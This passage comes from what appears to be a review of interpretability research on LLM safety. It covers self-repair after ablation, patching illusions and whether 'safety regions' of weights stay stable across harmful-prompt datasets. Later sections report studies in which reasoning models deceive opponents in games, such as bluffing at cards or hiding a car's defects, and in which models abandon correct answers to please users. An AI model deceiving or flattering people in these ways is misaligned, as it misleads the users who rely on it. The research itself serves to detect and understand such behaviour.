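In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the difference between the two changes, here −0.3 − (−2.0) = 1.7. They found it for individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so that the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about the most important heads, which tend to stand out even after partial repair. Borderline heads are at greater risk of being misclassified.

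One remedy is to remove components together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the answer to three heads that copy the name and eight backup heads. Removing the three heads lowered the margin between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

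Gong and colleagues measured every other head's effect twice, once with the three copying heads present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at separating the known backups from other heads. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any measurement of single heads in the intact model.

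However, the method needs a starting set of heads. If two safety heads each fully compensate when the other is removed, the search meant to supply that set will find neither. The ranking was also much less informative outside the known backups. Across twelve further tests, its correlation with the repair each head actually carried out averaged only about 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair is not a reaction to the removal at all. They studied how four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, switching one or two neurons to their activity on the opposite version of the statement cut the margin for the right verdict by more than half. They then changed these neurons' activity in steps and measured what later units contributed. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a nearly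 straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the neurons behave normally, 0 when their activity is halfway between its values on the true and the false version, and −1 when it is fully switched to its value on the other version. The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on these neurons. Of the 81 units tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. They oppose the neurons' signal in the intact model, and removing the signal just ends that opposition.

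The dampening neuron in the invented table is a counterweight. It was already cancelling half of the head's signal before any component was removed, so it would be misleading to say that the head was contributing 2.0 to the refusal. The second head is harder to classify. Gong and colleagues describe such heads as dormant backups that become active, while Ahmad and colleagues think that most of them also follow a slope. The backups' response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the copying heads, which fits a slope. But Ahmad and colleagues tested their account mainly on a single task with a one-word answer, and it is unclear how far it applies to longer answers such as refusals.

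What a head contributes now can be very different from what would change without it, and this difference matters in practice to safety researchers. Zhou and colleagues suspect redundancy in Llama-2, but this remains a guess until someone also removes the supposed backups.

### Activity that no input would produce

A removal can put a network into a state that no real input would cause, and training gives the model no reason to handle such states sensibly. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to a side effect of this kind. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so dividing by the new size $S'$ leaves everything else slightly larger. When nothing else in the network responds, the score of the correct token changes by

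$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a score of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 (all invented). The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The head seems to be worth less than half of what it contributed, although every other component has done exactly what it did before. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to around 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling and treat the figure as rough. Ahmad and colleagues put it at 4.5 per cent at most in the cases they checked.

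Setting activity to zero is particularly risky because zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones (invented values again), so its neutral value is 2. Zeroing the neuron pushes it below its normal value for a false statement, which sends later layers an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. Replacing the activity with its average over many inputs is about neutral overall, though not for each prompt. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeroing, or holding the size $S$ fixed during the removal. Huang used zeroing throughout and names this as a limitation.

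Large disturbances can also damage a model's writing in general. Keyword scoring can then count incoherent text as compliance, or give a perfect refusal score to a damaged model that repeats "I'm sorry" in reply to everything. Reading a sample of the answers catches the most obvious cases.

Checking how a removal affects unrelated text reveals more than measuring the target behaviour alone. Gong and colleagues compared several sets of eight heads to see which best reproduced the effect of removing the known backups. On the name margin, removing random heads differed from that effect by 1.24, and removing the heads chosen by their method differed by 0.99, a small difference. But removing the random heads disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text considerably more (a KL divergence of 0.24 against 0.14). In a refusal study, the equivalent check is whether the model still answers harmless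 requests well.

### The patching illusion

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it inserts activity from a real run. This helps less when researchers patch only one direction inside a component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a patch can change a model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

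If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are a component's activity on two prompts, and $v$ is a direction of length one, then patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

In an invented example, a component's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can affect the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. A researcher patches the activity from A into B along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which changes the activity on B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, so the model's answer may change. If it does, the researcher concludes that the direction carries the relevant information, although the first number has no effect on the answer and the second did not differ between the prompts.

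Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, in the task with Mary and John. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching that direction reduced the margin between the right and the wrong name by 46.7 per cent, yet patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, did not reduce it. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. In contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the margin, even without its disconnected part.

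Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, responded to an earlier version of the paper and rejected the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the later conference version of the paper.) Their main argument is a counterexample, which uses a tiny network from the original paper that copies its input. Both sides accept a particular direction in this network as genuine, but it keeps only 20 per cent of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, so the test would reject a correct explanation. They see no reason why a network's real representations should avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore.

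Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence. The patch that removed 46.7 per cent of the margin changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction would probably not have worked for other facts.

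The counterexample shows that a large drop after removing the disconnected part is a reason to suspect a direction, but does not prove it illusory. The objection about the 4.2 per cent offers limited reassurance, because many studies report partial shifts in scores as evidence. Whatever we call the effect, a dormant pathway cannot explain how the model behaves without patching.

Patching a whole attention head avoids this problem because all of the head's activity then comes from one real prompt. In the invented component, a full patch would give (1, 0), leaving the dormant number at 0. Claims about directions within an MLP layer are more vulnerable to the problem. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction, a safer place to patch. Researchers can guard against the problem by also patching the whole component and by testing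 the direction on prompts they did not use to find it.

### The ladder of causal claims

Huang ranks claims about a component by strength, from correlation up to a full account of what the component does. The table lists the experiments that can support each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The component's activity or attention changes along with the behaviour | Whether the component affects anything |
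| Decodability | A probe predicts the behaviour from the activity on new inputs | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention effect | A correctly placed ablation or patch changes the behaviour on new prompts, by more than for matched random components | Whether the damage is general |
| Specific contribution | The effect is reliably larger on the target behaviour than on comparison tasks | What the component computes |
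| Mechanistic role | Further interventions and varied inputs show what the component responds to and what it passes on | Whether the account holds in other settings |

A correlation between a head's activity and a behaviour is the weakest kind of evidence that the head causes the behaviour, even when the correlation is strong. Researchers studying sycophancy found a head whose attention shifts with the behaviour but has no causal effect on it, and Wu and colleagues point to similar cases among the neurons of a larger GPT-2 model. Probes provide only the second-weakest kind of evidence, however accurate they are.

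Huang's own assessment places the five heads in GPT-2 small on the third rung. The DistilGPT2 heads arguably reach the fourth, but the evidence for this comes from a single comparison task. Patching one direction also belongs on the third rung, and the dispute over illusions is about what more is needed to reach the fifth.

The refusal studies reach about the same rung. The flattening result in Llama-2 clearly reaches the third rung, but the model's small losses on multiple-choice tests are only weak evidence for the fourth. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching single heads produced effects too small to support much of a claim about any of them. These small effects don't show that the heads are merely correlated with refusal, because after self-repair a head that contributes to refusal can produce the same result as one that does nothing.

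## Do different harmful prompts point to the same components?

In every removal experiment, researchers use a set of harmful requests to decide which components to remove. If a different set would have led them to different components, the finding may reflect the requests more than the model. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for several published methods of locating a "safety region", a subset of a model's weights that supposedly controls how it handles harmful requests. They concluded that current methods do not find a stable region. Their figures are more compatible with a stable region than this conclusion suggests, but most of the stable part seems to serve ordinary tasks as well.

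The question matters partly because many studies use the same few prompt sets. One of Zhou and colleagues' three datasets was AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses AdvBench requests to estimate how much each parameter matters for safety. If two studies use AdvBench and find the same component, we can't count the second as independent confirmation.

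### What a safety region would have to be

Li and colleagues argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three criteria:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- **Locality:** changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region, even if each set covers a different kind of harm.

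Most earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but none had tested convergent identifiability, which is whether different harmful prompts lead to the same region of weights. If the region changes with the prompts, a developer who wants to protect refusal by freezing it during later training has no definite list of weights to freeze.

### How the methods choose

The methods differ in the size of the unit they select. SNIP and Wanda score single weights. Both began as pruning methods, and *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) applied them to safety. SNIP estimates how much the model's loss on a refusal would change if a weight were zero. If $L(x)$ is the negative log-probability of the refusal to request $x$, the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is

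$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and setting the weight to zero changes the weight by $-W_{ij}$, so the product of the two approximates the effect of removal. For a weight of 0.02 and a derivative of 5 (invented values), the estimate is 0.1 nats. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the weights.

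Wanda instead estimates the change in a matrix's output. Zeroing $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$, where $x_j$ is the $j$-th input, so the score is the weight's absolute value times the overall size of that input across the dataset. Both methods then select the highest-scoring few per cent of weights in every matrix.

SafeNeuron uses "neuron" to mean a whole row or column of a weight matrix, which is broader than usual because it includes parts of the attention matrices. For each harmful request, the method measures how much the model's internal activity changes when a neuron is removed, and lists the 1,000 or 2,000 neurons in each matrix whose removal changes it most. The safety region consists of the neurons listed for every request. The score doesn't measure refusal, so the region could include neurons that the model needs for reading any sentence.

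NLSR examines the changes that safety training makes. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each weight matrix. The method exaggerates the safety training to get an extra-cautious model, compresses the resulting matrices, and selects the 20 per cent of entries with the largest magnitude. SafeLayer selects consecutive layers in the middle of the network.

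### Ten datasets, ten regions

Li and colleagues ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests. One was the set from the method's original paper, and they sampled the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. Each set contained 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. To compare the ten regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$, they used intersection over union:

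$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

The overlap is the number of units that all ten regions share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. They also ran each method on harmless instructions to find a "utility region", removed it from every safety region, and calculated the overlap again.

| Method and unit | Models | Overlap | Overlap without the utility region |
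|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, single weights | Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, single weights | The same four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron, rows or columns | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, LoRA weights | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, LoRA weights | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, LoRA weights | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
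| SafeLayer, layers | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini | No region identified | No region identified |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also depend on how many weights the researchers selected. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the SNIP overlap rose from 0.29 when they took the top 1 per cent to 0.42 when they took the top 9 per cent. Wanda's figures are probably higher partly because the requests affect its scores only through the size of the inputs to each weight, so a large weight tends to score highly whatever the text is about.

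SafeLayer has two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. In that stage, researchers compare the model's activity on pairs of questions, layer by layer. In the middle layers, pairs of harmless questions begin to look different from pairs of one harmless and one harmful question. Li and colleagues found this pattern with all ten datasets in all four models.

The second stage is supposed to find the exact boundaries of the region. Researchers scale the weights of a candidate range of layers up or down and count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, but neither reproduced the published count for the unmodified Llama 2. The upper boundary also varied across three different sets of 731 questions, and Llama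 2 had several candidates for it. The evidence that middle layers distinguish harmful from harmless questions is therefore good but correlational, and the test did not support the claim that a definite block of layers controls refusal.

### What an overlap of 0.29 means

Li and colleagues describe most of these overlaps as low to moderate, and say the ideal is exactly 1. They don't compare the overlaps with those expected by chance or calculate how much of each region the ten datasets share, but both can be worked out from the definition.

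Suppose each of $n$ regions were a random selection of a fraction $q$ of the weights. A given weight would be in all of them with probability $q^n$ and in at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, so the expected overlap would be about

$$\frac{q^n}{1-(1-q)^n}$$

For ten regions of 1 per cent each, the overlap expected by chance is about $10^{-19}$. For ten regions of 20 per cent, as in NLSR, it is roughly one in nine million, so even the 0.01 in Mistral is tens of thousands of times higher than chance. However, exceeding chance is only weak evidence of a shared safety region, because large weights will recur for reasons unrelated to safety.

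The more useful question is how much of a typical region is common to all ten. Let every region contain $s$ weights, of which $c$ are common to all. The union contains at least $s$ weights. It contains at most $c + n(s-c)$, which happens if no weight outside the common part appears twice. Since the overlap $I$ is $c$ divided by the size of the union,

$$I \;\le\; \frac{c}{s} \;\le\; \frac{nI}{1+(n-1)I}$$

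With $I = 0.29$ and $n = 10$, the common part makes up between 29 and 80 per cent of each region, so the regions can share most of their weights despite the low score. For example, suppose ten regions of 100 weights share 80, and the other 20 in each region are unique to it. The union has 80 + 200 = 280 weights, so the overlap is 80/280, or 0.29.

Even at the low end of the range, the regions overlap substantially, because the common part can be that small only if most of the other weights appear in nearly all of the ten regions. Anywhere in the range, two regions must share at least two-thirds of their weights on average.

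By the same formula, an overlap of 0.72 means that 72 to 96 per cent of each region is common to all ten, while NLSR's overlap of 0.01 in Mistral means that at most 9 per cent is. If the regions differ in size, as SafeNeuron's do, these limits apply to the common part as a share of the average region. So the conclusion that no stable region exists is right for NLSR in Mistral, but for the other weight and neuron results it is right only if "region" means an exact list. Those results are compatible with a substantial core and a boundary that shifts with the sample, a possibility that Li and colleagues mention.

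### What the common core is for

A stable core is only useful as a *safety* region if it is specific to safety, and here the results are much less encouraging. Removing the utility region lowered the overlap in every case, which means that it removed a larger share of the common core than of the rest. We can work out a minimum for that share. Before the removal, the ratio of common to other units is $I/(1-I)$. Afterwards it is $I'/(1-I')$, where $I'$ is the new overlap. If the utility region contains a share $a$ of the core, then

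$$a \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I'/(1-I')}{I/(1-I)}$$

with equality if it contains none of the other units. For SafeNeuron in Llama 2, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16, so at least 88 per cent of the neurons common to all ten regions also belonged to the utility region. In the other three models the minimum is 82 to 85 per cent. For single weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, comparing small regions, it is about two-thirds with Wanda and a little under half with SNIP.

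This is what we would expect if a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The shared units may still matter for refusal, and the lower overlap isn't necessarily more meaningful, because subtracting the utility region also removes units that the model needs for both refusal and utility. However, the units found consistently across datasets are mostly ones that a developer could not change without risking damage to the model's other abilities.

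### When the requests really differ

Since at least nine of the ten datasets came from a single collection, the main experiment varied the sample more than the kind of request. In one check, Li and colleagues used SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the datasets one at a time and recalculating the overlap without the utility region. When they started with the original dataset and finished with one of the nine similar ones, the final addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3 per cent, so it seemed to be levelling off. When they added the original dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7 per cent, which shows that agreement among similar datasets was a poor predictor of agreement with a different one.

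They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to produce more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda figures are based on ten pairs drawn from five datasets, and the pairs are not independent because each dataset appears in four of them. For SNIP in the smaller Llama 2, chance could easily explain the result (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). The pattern is plausible, but confirming it would require more categories of harm.

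### What carries over to attention heads

Li and colleagues did not test attention heads, and their overlap figures are little evidence of whether lists of safety heads are stable. Each head in Llama-2-7b-chat has about 2.1 million weights, so a method that selects 1 per cent of every matrix includes about 21,000 weights per head in the region on average. Applied to ten datasets, the method could select different weights inside the same few heads, and the weight overlap would be low even though the heads were the same. High overlap would be just as uninformative if the shared weights were spread evenly over all the heads.

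The test is easy to apply elsewhere. Researchers could run a head-scoring method on ten sets of requests and compare the resulting lists of heads. Two random lists of ten heads out of 1,024 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of sharing even one, so a few shared heads would be far above chance. Zhou and colleagues saw similar effects on two datasets when they used one fixed set of heads for a whole dataset, but two is few, and the single-collection problem means the sets need to come from different sources. The entanglement with ordinary tasks probably occurs elsewhere too, since Llama 2's heads seem to have acquired most of their contribution to refusal before safety training.

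### Different parts, one mechanism

A deeper objection to judging stability by overlap is that two lists of components can differ because the model has several ways to do the same job and the search happened to pick different ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five small Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

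The researchers' main task was copying. The model reads five words, then a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and should predict the target next. They kept this task fixed but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each condition, they drew three samples and ran an automated search that deletes connections between attention heads and MLP blocks as long as the model's predictions barely change. This produced 75 circuits.

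The circuits looked different but did the same thing. In the largest model, the average overlap was only 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. But connections that the search found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own. A circuit also did about as well on a fresh sample from the same band as on its own sample.

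The strictness of the comparison made a large difference. In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy, which on its own would suggest little common mechanism. Adding the connections present in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Li and colleagues' overlap measure is just as strict, since a weight that appears in nine out of ten regions counts against stability. Counting the units that appear in most regions would be fairer.

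Agreement was also much higher for heads than for connections. The core common to all conditions contained a disproportionate number of induction heads and the earlier heads they rely on. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads were in the core. The connections unique to one condition mostly involved heads with no specific role in copying.

To check whether these tests would find a common mechanism even where none exists, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained tiny transformers to follow two rules, copying the answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, with a cue indicating which to use. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule. Connections specific to one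 rule did not help with the other.

A smaller replication on grammar, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are", gave mostly the same result. Both tasks are very different from refusal. Each has a single correct word as its answer, the models are small and have had no safety training, and only word frequency varied between conditions. Requests for malware and hate speech differ far more than rare and common words do, so they may well engage different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same head carried different signals under different prompt templates, so identical lists of components don't guarantee an identical mechanism.

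A transfer test would settle the matter for safety. It would locate components using one kind of harmful request, remove them, and measure the effect on another kind. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, ran this test on the weights that help a model write harmful answers once its refusals have failed. They used a version of SNIP that keeps the sign of the score to separate weights that promote harmful answers from weights that suppress them, and they excluded weights important for ordinary instructions.

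Removing the weights located using one kind of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other kind. For each test, the researchers excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the categories were malware and privacy. They measured harmful answers with refusals suppressed, so extra refusals alone do not explain the reduction. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the weights for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, while their overlap with the weights for trivia questions was close to zero.

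This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any overlap figure, because it measures what the weights do. But it concerns producing harmful text, not refusing to, and Orgad and colleagues used requests from AdvBench to locate the weights for every category, though they tested on a separate dataset. Li and colleagues did not measure how removing the region found with one dataset affects refusals on another, so it remains unclear whether the weights that differ between their regions affect refusal.

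## Do components found for one safety behaviour matter for others?

Orgad and colleagues showed that weights found using one kind of harmful request also matter for other kinds. A harder test is to find components using one behaviour and see whether they matter for another. This has worked for similar behaviours, such as bluffing at cards and misleading a used-car buyer, but the studies discussed here did not try it between behaviours as different as refusal and deception.

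A head that is necessary for everything the model does would pass any test of transfer, so evidence of transfer is much stronger when there is also evidence that the head does something specific.

### Five games in which deception pays

The strongest positive result concerns deception. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five environments in which a model has information that another player lacks and can gain by misleading them. Fixed rules determine which actions count as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's wording.

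| Environment | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Plays cards face down and claims they have a certain rank | At least one card does not match the claim |
| Maze Guide | Sees the whole maze and directs an explorer who sees only part of it | The recommended move is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Recommends one of several products and earns a commission | Recommending the product that pays the adviser most and is worst for the investor |
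| Car Sales | Knows a used car's defects and answers a buyer's questions | Concealing the defect the buyer asks about |
| Offer Negotiation | Responds to a job offer | Claiming to hold a better offer that does not exist |

The prompts never tell the model to deceive anyone, although some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer. The car seller must choose between two actions, one named for disclosing the issue and the other for concealing it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model deceives when the prompt points out an opportunity to do so, which is easier to study than deception a model comes up with unaided.

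The four models are open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. Three are versions of Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion) that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Merrill and Srivastava sampled several responses to each situation and kept only the situations where the model was honest in some responses and deceptive in others. This gives well-matched pairs of honest and deceptive responses, but leaves out situations where a model always deceives.

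### The sentence where a model commits

To find out when a model settles on deception, the researchers cut its reasoning off after sentence $k$, let the model continue from there 50 times, and calculated the counterfactual deception rate:

$$\hat p(k) = \frac{\text{number of continuations that end in deception}}{50}$$

Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence of reasoning a commitment juncture if including it raises the share of continuations that end in a false claim by more than 0.3. In an invented card game, 10 of 50 continuations end in a false claim when the reasoning stops after the eleventh sentence. When the reasoning also includes the twelfth sentence, "I'll say these are both fives", 40 of 50 do, so the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With 50 samples for each rate, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.1, so sampling noise alone would rarely produce a rise of more than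 0.3.

Human readers mostly agreed that the reasoning changes at these sentences. A majority of readers expected deception in 26 per cent of cases when the passage stopped just before the juncture, and in 79 per cent when it included the juncture.

However, many deceptive responses have no juncture. The researchers found a juncture in 58 per cent of the deceptive responses from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in only 16 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-20B. In the others, the rate presumably rose gradually or was high from the start. The head experiment does not cover those responses.

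Before intervening on any heads, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four environments to recognise junctures in the fifth. Classifiers that saw only the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing, so the environments share no vocabulary of deception that the classifiers could pick up. Classifiers that used summaries of the model's attention patterns scored between 0.64 and 0.73, which is modest but real transfer. But attention patterns predicted sudden turns towards honesty about as well (0.66 to 0.71), which suggests that they reflect the model reaching a decision, whatever that decision is.

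### Heads chosen on a card game

For the main experiment, the researchers paired each deceptive juncture sentence with an honest sentence that the model had produced from the same starting point. They ranked the heads by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching on each head. Then they patched the honest activity into the top head, the top two, the top four and so on, stopping at the smallest set that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence on a sample of Bluff games. They then tested this set, unchanged, on new Bluff games and on the other environments.

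If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives the original deceptive sentence, and $\ell_{\text{patched}}$ is the same quantity after patching, the reduction in per cent is

$$100\left(1 - e^{\,\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell}\right)$$

The table's first two result columns show this reduction for the selected heads. The last three are from control experiments outside Bluff.

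| Model | Heads in the set | Bluff | Other environments | Random heads from the same layers | Deceptive donors | Deceptive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 | 52.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 10.8 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 | 48.2 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 | 30.7 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 | 77.3 | 31.4 | 69.1 | 50.6 |

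The figures outside Bluff are averages over four environments, or three for Qwen-7B, according to the notes on the full results. Heads drawn at random from the whole network had about as little effect as random heads from the same layers.

The last two controls use the selected heads but change what goes into them. In the deceptive-donor control, the researchers inserted activity averaged over ten deceptive sentences from unrelated responses. In the deceptive-direction control, they added the average difference between deceptive and honest activity, which should, if anything, make a deceptive sentence more likely.

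Outside the card game, every set of heads kept at least two-thirds of its original effect, and that effect was much larger than that of random heads. Heads chosen using false claims about cards therefore also affect sentences about commissions, oil leaks and job offers. None of the refusal experiments on single heads or small groups included a transfer test this broad.

### What the patch did to the deception

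It is less clear that these heads carry anything specific to deception. In GPT-OSS-20B, inserting deceptive activity from other responses reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 69 per cent, almost as much as inserting honest activity (77 per cent), with standard errors of about 5 points each. Even pushing the heads towards deception halved the probability. This model has the largest headline effect but gives the weakest evidence that the heads are specific to deception, because almost any disturbance of them makes the sentence less likely. In the Llama model, inserting honest activity reduced the probability by about 10 points more than inserting deceptive activity. The difference is convincing only in the two Qwen models, at 34 and 28 points.

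The measure also tracks only one exact sentence. Halving the probability of every token in an 18-token sentence makes the sentence about 260,000 times less likely. But a model that no longer writes "I'll say these are both fives" could write "Better to pass them off as fives" instead, which is just as deceptive.

The honest donor sentence continues the same reasoning as the original deceptive sentence, so it gives the model a coherent alternative, whereas the deceptive donor sentences come from other situations. A fairer comparison would use a second deceptive sentence from the same starting point. If that lowered the probability of the original just as much, the heads would be carrying the sentence's content, and its honesty would not explain the result.

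Merrill and Srivastava did run one test that measured what the model went on to do. They used Bluff to calculate the average difference between honest and deceptive activity in the selected heads of Qwen-7B, and added it while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. In each environment, they started from ten points at which deception was likely. The deception rate fell in every environment, from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent on average. This drop is much smaller than the reductions in the table, although the researchers point out that the model was free to return to deception once the steering stopped. The test is much better evidence of transfer than the table, because the rules of each environment determined whether the model had deceived anyone, but it covers only one model and about 50 starting points.

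A separate problem with the maze is that any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, even an innocent mistake, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, which should make mistakes less common, but a small model can still misread the list. To the extent that the label includes mistakes, success in the maze is evidence about bad navigation rather than deception.

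All five environments are games that reward the model for exploiting hidden information. A model that hides its abilities from its developer, or falsely reports that it ran a test, may have no such reward in its prompt. Success in four held-out settings is evidence about these situations only to the extent that the settings resemble them. The models have at most 20 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the systems whose deception would worry people most.

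On the ladder of causal claims, the result is a well-controlled intervention effect that transfers across one family of deceptions. To reach the next rung, researchers would have to patch the same heads while the model makes an unrelated decision, such as which of two correct methods to use for a sum, and find a smaller effect than patching has on deception. Merrill and Srivastava suggest extending their approach to wrong solutions, hallucinations and unsafe plans, and testing whether these share mechanisms with deception.

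### Sycophancy and truthfulness

Giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees is a more ordinary failure of honesty. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch popular misconceptions. After each answer, the user replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They counted how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

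Probes were trained on each part of the network to tell dialogues in which the model gave in from dialogues in which it stood firm. Probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3 reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, but the dialogues include the model's second answer, so some of that accuracy may come from detecting an apology the model has already written. Among the attention heads, only a few in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

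Genadi and colleagues then pushed the activity of the best heads away from the sycophantic side of the probe. To test whether the effect transferred, they applied the settings that worked best on TruthfulQA to questions from two general knowledge and science exams, MMLU and ARC. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned.

| Intervention | Gemma-3: TruthfulQA | MMLU | ARC | Llama 3.2: TruthfulQA | MMLU | ARC |
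|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Sycophancy direction in heads | 34.4 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

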